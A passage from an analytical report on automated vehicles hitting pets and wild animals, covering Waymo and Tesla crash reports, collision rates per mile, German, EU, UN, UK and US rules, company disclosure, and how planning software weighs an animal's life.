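| May 2026, Los Angeles | Domestic animal | 1:15 p.m. | 28 mph | 17 m | Yes |

In two of the narratives, Waymo wrote that the car "slowed to yield" to the animal. In the other four, it didn't state whether the car braked. Waymo writes these accounts and has a reason to mention braking when it happened, so the omission is weak evidence that the car braked late or not at all. NHTSA's form has a field for the speed before the crash, but the narratives don't give the speed at impact, so it is unclear how much the cars that "slowed to yield" had slowed.

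A planner that protects passengers and the car should brake at least as readily for a deer as for a raccoon, but slowing is mentioned only in the raccoon's narrative. The deer may have appeared later. Without knowing how far away each animal was when the car first detected it, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether late detection or a high braking threshold explains the difference.

Each animal had probably only just reached the car's path when it was hit, since the point of contact was on the side it came from. The deer came from the right and made contact with the front right of the car, and the raccoon came from the left and made contact with the front left. In Los Angeles, the animal ran from the west side of the street toward a southbound car, so it also came from the right, and the front right of the car hit it.

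In a case like this, the car can avoid the collision without stopping. Suppose the deer was crossing at 10 m/s and needed another 3.5 m, or 0.35 seconds, to get completely clear of the car. A car at 48 mph can arrive 0.35 seconds later if it brakes hard for about 1.5 seconds. With the half-second delay, it would have to detect the deer about 35 m away, compared with 44 m for a full stop. This assumes that the deer keeps running, and a deer that freezes in the headlights would still be in the way.

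A passenger in the Burlingame car was not wearing a seat belt. Hard braking from 48 mph could throw an unbelted passenger into the seat in front, so a planner that accounts for seat belts might brake less hard for the deer. Waymo reported no injuries, and its narrative doesn't link the car's response to the seat belt.

Waymo filed both wild-animal reports under the five-day rule because a truck towed the car away each time. Even a collision with a raccoon, which weighs perhaps 5 to 10 kg, may lead to a tow. A person can drive home with a broken headlight or bumper, but a driverless car with a damaged sensor may have to wait for a truck even if the repair is small.

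#### Parked cars and lying dogs

Both Austin collisions happened on narrow stretches with vehicles parked along the curb, and in both the animal came out from beside a parked vehicle. If the gap between the parked vehicles and the moving car is 1 m, a cat running at 5 m/s crosses it in 0.2 seconds, which is less time than a car needs to begin braking. Driving more slowly past parked vehicles would help, and a developer has to choose that speed before the car detects a cat. Better cameras or a higher weight for cats would not help once the cat is visible.

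Earlier reports follow the same pattern. In Tempe, Arizona, in January 2025, a Waymo car passing a line of stopped traffic at 21 mph killed a domestic animal that came out from between the vehicles (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9822*). In Phoenix that May, a car had just passed two parked vehicles and was merging back into its lane when an animal came out from in front of the second one, and the car's passenger side hit it (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10957*). Braking does little to help when an animal hits the side of the car. In Phoenix in June 2024, a cat ran in front of a Waymo car from the left, and the rear of the driver's side then struck it (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-8120*). The cat may have turned back.

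Two collisions from late 2024 are harder to attribute to an animal's sudden movement, because the dogs were lying still. At 10:12 a.m. in San Francisco, a car traveling at 31 mph struck a small dog that another vehicle had apparently already hit (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9177*). At 9:50 p.m. in Phoenix, a car traveling at 30 mph struck a dog "lying motionless in the lane" (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9569*).

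A car at 30 mph can stop in 20 m, and the dogs made no sudden movement that the software had to predict. Traffic ahead may have hidden them until the car was close. The software may also have missed a low, still shape, or classified it as debris that the car could safely drive over. Each cause would need a different fix. Deaths caused by automated vehicles are also hard to count from these reports, because the first dog might have died of its earlier injuries and the second may already have been dead.

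Eight of these 12 collisions happened at night, including five of the six in the first table. Cats and raccoons are more active at night, which may help explain this. Darkness itself might matter less to Waymo's cars than to cars with only cameras, because Waymo's carry lidar. If half of Waymo's driving took place after dark, at least eight of 12 collisions would happen at night by chance about one time in five.

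### Cases that reached the public

Most animal collisions get no public attention. Those that made the news mainly involved pets in San Francisco, whose owners and neighbors could speak up for them.

On May 21, 2023, a Waymo car killed a small dog on Toland Street, a block from one of the company's depots. It was the first death Waymo had reported, according to Fudzilla's *Waymo autonomous car kills pet dog*. The car was in autonomous mode with a test driver behind the wheel. Waymo said the dog ran into the street in front of the car from behind a parked vehicle, and that its system correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it. If so, classification worked, and the remaining question is whether the car could have driven more slowly or braked sooner. The test driver did not prevent the collision either, which suggests there was little time, though a person supervising a car reacts more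 slowly than one driving it.

KitKat's death in October 2025 drew much more attention. The cat lived at Randa's Market in the Mission District, and people there called him the mayor of 16th Street. Waymo first said he had darted under the car as it was pulling away from a stop. In December, The New York Times published surveillance footage that made this account look incomplete. Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a reprint of a Daily Mail article, reports that a bystander crouched near the front of the car and tried to coax KitKat away from the tire, but the cat moved farther underneath and the car drove off.

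The footage raises a question of memory and inference rather than reaction time, because KitKat was near the wheel before the car moved. The car could have waited if its software had kept track of him. A human driver who saw someone crouching at the bumper and calling to something under the car would probably have guessed that an animal was there. Software can make the same guess only if its developers have trained it to treat such behavior as evidence of a hidden animal.

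Weeks later, at about 8 p.m. on November 30, another Waymo car hit a small unleashed dog near Scott and Eddy streets. The dog had severe pelvic injuries, and its family later had it put down. Waymo confirmed the contact. The November 2025 report in the table probably describes this collision, because the city, month and time match. If so, the report gives few details of it. The narrative states that the car made contact with a domestic animal in its lane and that the animal "sustained injuries", but not where the animal came from or how the car responded. The injury severity field reads "Property Damage. No Injured Reported".

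The best-known Tesla case is a 2024 collision with a deer. The owner, who posted the dashcam video, wrote that the car hit the deer at full speed and did not stop even then. Failing to stop after the collision is a separate failure from not detecting the deer beforehand, since a motion sensor can easily measure such an impact. Tesla is not known to have given its own account.

Tesla's robotaxis had one reported animal collision in the year to July 2026. In September 2025, one failed to avoid a dog that ran into the road in Austin. Tesla said the dog ran away afterward, according to Samaa TV's *Tesla robotaxis involved in two remotely operated crashes in Texas*. NHTSA's data at first listed the car's speed as 27 mph. An updated Tesla report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, probably about the same dog, lists the car as stopped, with a safety monitor and no passengers aboard.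 Either one entry is wrong or the car stopped just before the dog reached it.

Avride, which runs automated Hyundais, also filed a report coded "Animal" in April 2026 for a car with a test operator aboard (Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*).

An advocacy group had counted 14 collisions and five deaths by December 2025. The 12 Waymo cases described here that had happened by then, including Paradise Valley, involved at least four deaths, so the group's figures are believable. They are best read as minimums, because the narratives often leave out whether the animal survived, and an injured cat that runs off may die where nobody finds it.

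### Collisions per mile

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive and doesn't adjust its counts for mileage. Anyone calculating a rate therefore has to combine the crash reports with mileage from another source.

Waymo reported at least nine crashes involving animals from July 2025 to July 2026, six of them involving domestic animals, according to Ghanamma. Waymo's published total of driverless miles rose from about 96 million at the end of June 2025 to 127 million at the end of September, a pace of about 124 million miles a year. At that pace, nine crashes would be about one per 14 million miles, and the six involving domestic animals about one per 21 million.

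These rates are rough because they are based on only nine events. Accounting for chance alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 30 million miles to one per 7 million. Waymo's fleet also grew during the year, so the true mileage was probably higher and the rate lower. However, "at least nine" may not be the full number, which would make the rate higher. Strictly, the raccoon collision should be excluded, because a test driver was aboard and the mileage covers only driverless trips.

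How Waymo compares with human drivers depends heavily on the baseline. Its overall rate looks about seven times better than the roughly one animal claim per two million miles that American insurers receive. But most of those claims are for deer and other animals that damage cars, often on rural roads where Waymo has barely operated.

For pets, the crude estimate from insurance claims was 50,000 dogs a year, or one per 66 million miles. Waymo's rate for domestic animals looks three times as high, but this comparison is no fairer, because the claims include a dog only if it damaged an insured car. None of the four domestic-animal narratives in the table mentions damage to the Waymo car, so probably none of those collisions would have led to a claim if a person had been driving.

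A human driver may also fail to notice a cat under the wheel, or notice and drive on. Waymo's collisions with animals are probably reported more often, because its cars record their surroundings, its passengers have phones, and NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each failure to report. A fair comparison would need human-driven cars on the same streets at the same hours, with cameras that capture every contact with an animal. A taxi or delivery company with dashcams could collect this data, but no published study appears to have done so for pets.

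Existing safety comparisons do not fill this gap. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, July 2026) covered an IIHS study of about 50 million Waymo miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. These rates combine all kinds of crash, and Waymo's animal collisions come to only about 0.07 per million miles on the estimate above. If animal collisions doubled and the study counted them all, the 68% advantage would shrink to about 67%, so the overall figure can't show whether a software update made the cars safer for animals.

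Waymo publishes its own comparison, which focuses on crashes that injure people, seriously injure them or set off air bags. A collision that kills a dog counts toward none of these measures unless it also injures a person or sets off an air bag. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) is based on the September 2026 update of the comparison.

If a crash is measured by how much it slows the car, killing almost any pet ranks among the mildest crashes. In notes on its safety data, Waymo (2025) marked three collisions with small animals as having changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. A 2,200 kg car that hits a 10 kg dog at 30 mph loses about 0.14 mph, and an animal would have to weigh about 76 kg to slow the same car by 1 mph.

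### The "pet destroyers" claim

In October 2026, Elon Musk said in a livestreamed interview with the group Tesla Owners of Silicon Valley that Waymo's cars are "like pet destroyers". He allowed that Waymo might have improved, but said that "they do run over a lot of pets". *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reported that he made the remark while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night. Musk also said Tesla's Austin service closed early because of difficulty seeing pets in the dark. He said Tesla had now solved the problem, but gave no data and no date for the update.

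Waymo's cars have killed pets, and the company has reported far more animal collisions than Tesla has for its robotaxis. Whether six domestic animals in about a year is a lot depends on the mileage. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 1,600 years to cover 21 million miles.

The totals of nine and one mostly reflect the size of the fleets. By November 2025, Tesla's robotaxis had driven only about 500,000 miles and hit one dog. Taken literally, that is about 40 times Waymo's rate for domestic animals, even though a safety monitor was aboard to help prevent collisions. At Waymo's rate, a fleet would have about a 2% chance of hitting at least one pet in 500,000 miles.

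That calculation is unfair to Tesla, though, because it stops counting miles soon after the collision. Tesla's fleet kept driving, and the company reported no other animal collision through July 2026. If its robotaxis had driven 5 million miles by then (a made-up figure), the chance of at least one pet collision at Waymo's rate would be about 21%. A single collision with a dog isn't enough evidence to show that either company's taxis are worse than the other's at avoiding pets.

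Musk's comparison also leaves out customers' Teslas, which have covered billions of miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Their collisions with pets are missing from NHTSA's data because the Level 2 rules require Tesla to report one only if the crash also killed a person, sent someone to hospital, struck a vulnerable road user or set off an air bag. If those cars hit pets only as often as Waymo's taxis do, they would hit about 48 per billion miles.

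## Who sets the weightings and what is disclosed

Neither Tesla nor Waymo has published how heavily its software weighs a collision with a pet, and the main laws on automated driving don't set a figure. Developers choose the weighting, usually through technical decisions by several teams. Lawmakers have mostly limited themselves to putting people first, which leaves open how hard a car should brake for a dog when the risk to people is small.

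### Decisions inside a company

Several teams affect how a vehicle responds to animals, though most of the employees involved would not describe their work as deciding how much a dog matters. The labeling team writes the instructions that determine whether annotators mark a cat at all. Perception engineers set confidence thresholds and minimum sizes, and planning engineers set penalties or rewards. Other teams choose the training clips and decide how many simulated dogs a new version must avoid before release. One team can undo another's work. If planning engineers double the penalty for hitting a dog while the labeling team merges dogs into "unknown", the cars may end up braking less for dogs.

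Large developers also have senior committees that approve releases. Waymo, for example, has described a safety board that handles safety questions its other teams cannot settle. Such committees rely on engineering standards that count only harm to people. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". Engineers who follow it rate the severity of each hazard from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Running over a cat without jolting the passengers rates S0, and the standard requires no safety measures for S0 hazards. Hitting a moose at highway speed would rate S3 because the collision could kill people in the car.

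Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a broader definition of safety in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). His definition counts injury or death to animals among the losses engineers should consider. A company that adopted it would have to decide, at least in its internal records, how many animal deaths to accept.

### The German ethics commission

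The German government took up the question in public when its transport minister appointed the 14-member Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). Its members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of Germany's largest motoring club, a consumer advocate, lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. None was listed as representing an animal welfare organization.

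The commission's seventh rule gives human life top priority when harm is unavoidable. The software must "accept damage to animals or property" if that is the only way to prevent harm to people. On its own, the rule appears to treat animals the same as property.

A later passage distinguishes animals from property. The commission reasoned that because animals are sentient, people have a duty to protect them from harm, though animals cannot have the same status as humans. If injury to people can be ruled out, protecting "highly developed animals" should "always have priority over simple (calculable) damage to property". The commission noted that German civil law gives animals a status separate from property, even though many property rules still apply to them.

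The resulting ranking puts people first, highly developed animals second and ordinary property third. If a car can avoid a dog only by scraping an empty parked car, this ranking means it should scrape the parked car, provided nobody would be hurt. A planner that counted only repair bills and human injuries would hit the dog.

The commission did not define "highly developed". Dogs, cats, horses and deer presumably qualify, while frogs may not. It also set no limit below which a risk to people is small enough to ignore. Hard braking always carries some risk to passengers and to people in the vehicle behind, so on a literal reading injury can never be ruled out and the dog never gets priority. A developer applying the passage has to choose a limit, which largely determines how much protection the dog receives.

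The commission knew that simple rankings can fail. It gave the example of property damage that could hurt people by causing an oil spill or cutting off a city's power. It adopted the seventh rule anyway because the rule was technically feasible and would reduce accidents in most cases. The words "simple (calculable)" probably mean that the rule does not rank such disasters below harm to animals.

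The ranking covers only cases in which the car must cause one harm or another. Most decisions about animals are more routine, such as whether to slow down on a tree-lined road or brake firmly for a cat that may turn back. The commission's fifth rule calls for defensive, anticipatory driving that prevents critical situations, but it mentions only risks to vulnerable road users. It gives no guidance on how much delay or discomfort an animal's life justifies.

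Under the commission's twelfth rule, guidance on programming automated vehicles should be as transparent as possible, communicated in public and reviewed by an independent body. In August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

### German road traffic law

Little of the passage on animals reached the statute. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. It may not weigh people by personal characteristics. Parliament passed the bill that year with this clause intact.

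The clause does not mention animals. In explaining it, the German government cited the commission's seventh rule but not the passage that ranks animals above property. Animal protection is a goal of the country's constitution, so a court could treat an animal's life as a legal interest that outweighs damage to a bumper. But a manufacturer could argue that the law treats an animal much like property.

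The statute may leave more room for animals than the seventh rule does. The commission put preventing any personal injury above animal welfare, while the statute explicitly gives top priority only to human life. If hard braking would save a dog but might bruise a passenger, the rule favors the passenger, whereas the statute requires the system to weigh the two interests and doesn't specify the outcome.

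A 2022 ordinance, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, sets the technical requirements. Its first annex requires vehicles to avoid collisions with other road users and uninvolved third parties where they can do so by braking or steering safely. The sensors must register all "objects, data or persons" needed for safe driving. The annex does not mention animals. Its collision tests cover pedestrians crossing at up to 7 km/h and cyclists crossing at up to 25 km/h, while a fleeing deer can run at more than 45 km/h.

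The annex leaves much of the testing to the manufacturer, which writes a catalog of test scenarios. The KBA, Germany's vehicle authority, selects scenarios from it for the approval process and can question whether the catalog covers enough situations. If the manufacturer leaves out deer, the KBA has to notice the omission. The ordinance also accepts compliance with ISO 26262 as proof that a hazard analysis meets the state of the art, which brings that standard's definition of harm into the approval.

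German authorities can obtain information about animal encounters that the public can't. The law requires operators to store data on accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, so a car that swerves around a dog should leave a record. Under the ordinance, only the KBA and the responsible regional authority may collect and use these data, and only to check compliance. The ordinance also requires the manufacturer to give its safety documentation to the vehicle's operator, but doesn't require publication. This falls well short of the public guidance that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wanted.

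### European Union type approval

In the EU, a manufacturer needs approval for a type of vehicle before selling it. A 2022 European Commission regulation sets the requirements for fully automated vehicles. The system must give the highest priority to protecting human life and must detect and respond to relevant objects. Examples include vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and "obstacles (e.g. debris, lost cargo)". The list is open-ended, so it can cover animals, but the performance requirements never mention them.

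A dog therefore fits most naturally into the category "obstacle". The regulation requires emergency braking or steering when an obstacle appears suddenly, so the car may have to respond to a dog in its path. But the requirement to take a road user's vulnerability into account would not apply to the dog, and the regulation gives a manufacturer no reason to treat it differently from a suitcase of the same size.

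In ordinary operation, vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers may not accelerate or brake at more than 2.4 m/s², which could make a large difference to animals. At that limit, a shuttle needs 37 m to stop from 30 mph, or 44 m with a half-second delay, while a car braking hard needs 20 m. The European Commission allows harder braking in emergencies, depending on the risk to occupants and other road users. The German ordinance has a similar limit and exception. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that exceeding the limit is justified for a pedestrian but not for a cat.

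The regulation also requires the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. The criteria concern vehicle occupants and other road users, so a manufacturer can meet them without counting animal deaths.

The European Transport Safety Council complained that the tests in the draft regulation focused mainly on other vehicles and did not adequately cover pedestrians and cyclists in cities. If the tests were inadequate even for people, regulators were unlikely to add much for animals. The European Commission amended the regulation in 2026, changing definitions and the provisions on automated valet parking. According to a 2026 paper from the German Bundestag's research service, EU type approval for Level 4 vehicles is still restricted.

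Driver-assistance systems follow a different approval process. According to Popa, six European countries had cleared Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) by early October 2026 by recognizing an approval from the Netherlands. One national authority's judgment about what a system must detect can therefore apply in several countries.

### The UN regulation

Animals have received more attention at the United Nations. Its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

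The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft of the global text, under which the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

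In May 2026, Sentient Futures, an advocacy group, proposed including animals in the regulation's definition of "other road user". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the official account of the discussion. The experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving. A table in an annex lists animal behaviors in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts called the definition critical and asked whether it would oblige vehicles to respond to insects. The experts postponed the matter until a July meeting.

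Insects pose a real drafting problem, since a car may hit hundreds of them on a summer drive, but that doesn't justify leaving out dogs and deer. The drafters could set a minimum size or limit the definition to vertebrates, and they could require a car to respond to an animal without requiring it to brake hard. A size limit would exclude frogs and small birds, though, so somebody would still have to decide which animals count.

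Two more modest proposals at the July meeting would change the guidance that accompanies the regulation, not the regulation. One, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, interprets "other road user" to include sentient beings that may be in a vehicle's path but cannot be expected to follow traffic rules, such as children and animals. The safety case would have to allow for their less predictable behavior. The other would add animals to the examples of driving situations and test scenarios. No outcome appears to be public.

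These changes would make it harder for a manufacturer to leave animals out of its tests. They would not determine how much weight a car must give to avoiding an animal, since the proposal groups children with animals only because both are unpredictable. A car could predict a dog's path very well and still have a planner that gives almost no weight to hitting the dog.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on July 30, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Interim drafts of amendments are due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs), so a binding change to the definition could take years.

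### British and American rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves most of the detail to a statement of safety principles that the transport secretary must prepare. Section 2 requires the principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". It does not mention animals. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to put the whole system into operation in the second half of 2027.

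The comparison with human drivers could still help animals. Under the Highway Code, drivers should pass animals slowly, give them plenty of room and be ready to stop. A vehicle that sped past a loose horse would fall short of that standard. The standard is much less clear for a cat that runs into the road, because careful drivers differ in how hard they brake for one.

The United States has no equivalent approval process at the federal level. The emergency-braking standard comes closest to a binding performance rule, and its tests use only a dummy vehicle and pedestrian mannequins. Under NHTSA's voluntary 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, systems should detect and respond to vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals and objects "that could affect safe operation of the vehicle". That condition clearly covers deer but may not cover an animal as small as a kitten.

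NHTSA is updating its guidance. It opened a year-long public comment period on July 31, 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. None of the proposed chapter titles mentions animals, but the chapters on behavioral competencies and on behavior after a crash could cover them. NHTSA also asked for comments on the UN text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

| Instrument | What it contains about animals | Status in December 2026 |
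|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules | People first, then "highly developed animals", then ordinary property | Advisory |
| German statute, accident-avoidance clause | No mention | In force since 2021 |
| German ordinance, first annex | No mention | In force since 2022 |
| EU regulation, performance requirements | No mention, but a dog could count as an obstacle | In force, amended in 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Animal behaviors in an annex | Due to take effect in early 2027 |
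| UK Automated Vehicles Act, section 2 | No mention | Full system planned for late 2027 |
| US emergency-braking standard | No animal in any test | Main deadline September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 |

### Duties after a collision

Some laws are more specific about what a driver must do after hitting an animal. In Britain, section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 requires drivers to stop if their vehicle injures a horse, cattle, ass, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog. They must give their details to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking, or else report the accident to the police within 24 hours. The list does not include cats, deer or foxes. In January 2023, Members of Parliament debated a petition to add cats, but the government declined to change the law.

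Other places have different lists. New York's includes cats, and the state requires drivers to take reasonable steps to get the animal the attention it needs. Swedish drivers must notify the police after hitting certain wild animals, including moose, deer, wild boar, wolves and bears. A driverless car that operated in all three places would need different rules in each, or one rule strict enough for all of them.

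To comply, the car first has to detect that it has hit something. Hitting a 10 kg dog at 30 mph slows a 2,200 kg car by about 0.06 m/s. If the impact lasts a twentieth of a second, the car decelerates at about 1.2 m/s², and a small pothole can produce a similar jolt. Detection can be more reliable if the software has also tracked an animal up to the bumper or if a rear camera shows one lying on the road.

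British law requires the car to distinguish a dog from a cat or fox, perhaps at night and after only a glimpse. The simplest solution is to stop after any suspected collision with an animal, but false alarms would also stop the car. If the software wrongly suspected a collision once every 10,000 miles, a fleet covering 124 million miles a year would make about 12,400 unnecessary stops. This might be acceptable if remote staff could check the video and release the car within a minute.

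Staff could also handle the remaining duties by talking to the animal's owner through the car's speakers, giving the company's details, and calling the police or a vet. A passenger may be unable to help or unaware that anything has happened. The British statute puts the duty on "the driver", so rules for driverless vehicles need to name the responsible party. The company licensed to operate the vehicle is the obvious choice.

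The EU regulation requires an automated vehicle to aim to stop after a traffic accident. The vehicle may resume only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that it is in a safe operating state. If hitting an animal counts as a traffic accident, this applies regardless of species. But the checks concern the vehicle's condition, so a car could pass them with an injured cat still underneath. The vehicle must also record any "detected collision", which excludes undetected ones.

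### What five companies disclose

Companies publish far more about their methods than about how they treat animals. The table covers the three American robotaxi companies, the driverless truck company Aurora, and Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go taxi service in China.

| Company | Main publications on safety or design | Most specific information about animals | Published weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
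| Waymo | Safety data, research papers, accounts of its release process | Crash reports and statements about individual pets | None known |
| Tesla | Crash statistics, software release notes | Detection gain in 2022, training on "small animals" in 2026 | None known |
| Zoox | Safety reports | None known | None known |
| Aurora | Safety case framework | None known | None known |
| Baidu | Open-source Apollo code, research papers | No animal label among the main object types up to version 9.0 | Only in open-source code, with no separate figure for animals |

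Waymo's papers explain how it decides whether a release is safe enough, but they mostly measure harm to people. Its statements after collisions sometimes reveal more. It wrote that its system had correctly identified the dog on Toland Street in 2023, which implied that its cars could recognize dogs. Its public 3D labels don't show this. After KitKat's death, Waymo expressed sympathy and promised a donation to an animal charity, but it did not explain whether its software keeps track of animals that disappear under a car.

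Tesla has been the most open about its attempts to improve, but neither its 2022 nor its 2026 notes contain enough numbers to judge the result. Elon Musk's post about gray kittens was unusually frank for a chief executive, but he gave no detection rate. The claim that Tesla's taxis "cannot reliably see pets" is Popa's wording, not Musk's.

Aurora's safety case framework, published in 2021, lists the claims the company must support before its trucks can drive without a human driver, but the company keeps most of the evidence private. More detail on animals would be especially useful for trucks, which travel at highway speed and often at night. Hitting a deer barely slows a loaded truck, so Aurora could give deer a low weighting with little effect on its safety figures for people.

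Zoox, which Amazon owns, has described its sensors and safety systems in general terms. Baidu is the only one of the five whose planning code outsiders can inspect in any detail. This open-source code shows how Baidu's engineers once approached the problem, but the company's commercial taxis may use different software and settings.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies most often argue that such details are trade secrets. In January 2022, Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to stop it from releasing parts of a permit application, including how its cars handle certain situations and how the company analyzes collisions. A judge sided with Waymo the following month. In 2025, Tesla opposed the release of crash data that The Washington Post had requested from NHTSA, arguing that rivals could use the data to judge how well each version of its system worked.

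This argument is strong for source code and training methods but much weaker for the weight given to a dog. If a rival learned, for example, that Waymo penalizes hitting a dog 20 times as heavily as a hard stop, it would gain little, because it could not use the number without Waymo's detection and prediction software. Detection rates reveal more about a company's technology, but they also matter more to the public.

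Companies also have reason to fear the public reaction to a published weight. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager suggested that the company's automated cars would put their occupants first. After an outcry, the parent company, Daimler, had to clarify its position. Publishing a weight for dogs would invite a similar reaction, and lawyers could quote the figure after a collision. It could also mislead people, because a high weight doesn't protect a dog that the car fails to detect.

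A company with an end-to-end system can truthfully say that its code contains no weight for dogs. But it can still measure the car's braking threshold for dogs in simulation, and it chose any rewards and penalties used in training. Waymo's separate checking software must have some criteria for rejecting a path, even if the main model learned its behavior from data.

Regulators have not exempted learned systems from the need to be explainable. In October 2026, Japan told the UN working group that such systems make it hard to trace the causes of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a later summary of their views, governments and industry broadly agreed that explainability matters and that end-to-end systems should not be a special case.

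Companies could disclose how their cars behave without revealing any code. Each could run matched scenes with a child, a dog, a cat and a deer, by day and at night, and publish how often the car stopped in time and how hard it braked. The results would show what happens to the animal, though not the exact weight the system gives it. The same tests would apply equally to Waymo's hybrid design and Tesla's single network.

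## The value judgments contained in the software

Suppose a company ran matched tests and found that its cars brake later for a cat than for a dog. Engineers could explain part of the difference with measurements, such as the distance at which the sensors detect each animal. The rest would depend on how much the company thinks a cat's death matters, a value judgment that engineers cannot settle by measurement.

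### Fact and worth

The penalty for a collision combines judgments of both kinds. Leave aside harm to people and to the car, and split the penalty into *h*, the chance that the impact kills the animal, and *w*, the weight that the developers give its death. With *p* as the chance of a collision and *B* as the cost of hard braking, the condition for braking hard becomes

*p·h·w* > *B*

Engineers can estimate *p* from simulations and *h* from crash and veterinary records, but no record contains *w*. Suppose *p* is 20%, *h* is 90% and *B* is 1. If *w* is 4, the expected harm from carrying on is 0.72, which is less than *B*, so the car doesn't brake hard. If *w* is 6, the expected harm is 1.08, so the car brakes hard. Two teams that agree on every measurement could therefore program their cars differently if they choose different values of *w*.

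*B* also involves a judgment of worth. An accelerometer can measure how hard a stop throws a passenger forward, but not how much discomfort saving a cat justifies. Tran and colleagues interviewed experts for their 2025 study. One said that anyone who builds such values into a system should be clear "that's not science". Another said that ethical considerations still need data. For instance, a developer who wants to protect cats has to know how often the car detects them.

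### Worth inside technical settings

A developer who sets the penalty for hitting an animal equal to the expected damage to the vehicle has decided not to count the animal's own injuries. That is a value judgment, even though the numbers come from repair bills. A pedestrian damages a car far less than a moose does, but no developer would make the car brake less for the pedestrian for that reason.

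A minimum object size also has a technical purpose, because most tiny clusters of laser points are noise. One test for a value judgment is whether the developer would keep the limit if the sensors were perfect. Even with noisy sensors, the limit implies a judgment about how bad hitting a cat is compared with stopping hard unnecessarily. Suppose that removing the limit would save *m* cats and cause *n* unnecessary hard stops. Keeping it makes sense only if *m·C* < *n·B*, where *C* is the penalty for hitting a cat and *B* is the penalty for an unnecessary hard stop, so *C* must be less than (*n*/*m*)·*B*. If removing the limit would save one cat for every 500 unnecessary stops, a developer who keeps it has treated hitting a cat as less bad than 500 such stops. That may be reasonable, since some of those stops could injure people, but the developer may have been thinking only about noise.

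A scoring rule can also make a value judgment look like a statistical decision. The nuScenes benchmark leaves animals and wheelchairs out of its score because it has few examples of them, which is defensible in research. If a company used the same rule to approve software for automated taxis, a new version could miss more wheelchair users with no drop in its score. That would be unacceptable, so the company would add a separate test for wheelchairs. If it did not add one for animals, rarity would not explain the omission, because wheelchairs are rare in the data too.

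A single class for all animals may reflect only a shortage of training data. But if the planner looks up penalties by label, a kitten and a moose get the same penalty, which is a poor choice even for a developer who cares only about people.

There is some evidence that one value for all animals matches how people choose. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Two obstacles blocked the road, one in each lane, and participants had to choose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, people, groups, and animals such as a dog, a goat and a deer. The researchers then gave each obstacle a value *v* and predicted the choices from the difference between the two values. Apart from small corrections for lane, the chance that a participant spares A and hits B is

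*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v*_A − *v*_B)))

When participants had four seconds to decide, a model with a separate value for each obstacle predicted 91.6% of choices correctly. A model with one value for each category, such as animals or humans, did almost as well, at 91.2%.

The experiment had little chance of detecting differences between animals, though. It produced 909 usable choices at each speed, spread over 153 possible pairs, or about six per pair, and most pairs did not include two animals. Even so, the dog consistently had the highest value of any animal. The participants also chose only what to hit, so their answers don't show how hard a car should brake for a goat when the other lane is empty.

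Singer and Tse (2022), in *AI ethics*, looked for automated driving systems explicitly meant to protect animals on the road. They found evidence of such systems only for dogs, cats and animals large enough to damage the car. One would expect this pattern if companies counted only harm to people, vehicles and pet owners. But it is weak evidence of what companies intend, because they publish little and Tesla has since described training its software on "small animals".

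### Four views of what an animal is worth

Developers could justify a weight for animals in at least four ways. The table shows what each would change if a developer relied on it alone.

| What counts | Speed at dusk | Braking | After an impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only risk to people | Slower where large animals often cross | Hard for deer and moose, not for cats | Stop if the car or the animal could endanger someone |
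| The animal itself | Slower on more roads, including some with only small animals | Some braking for every animal likely to feel pain | Stop and get help for an injured animal |
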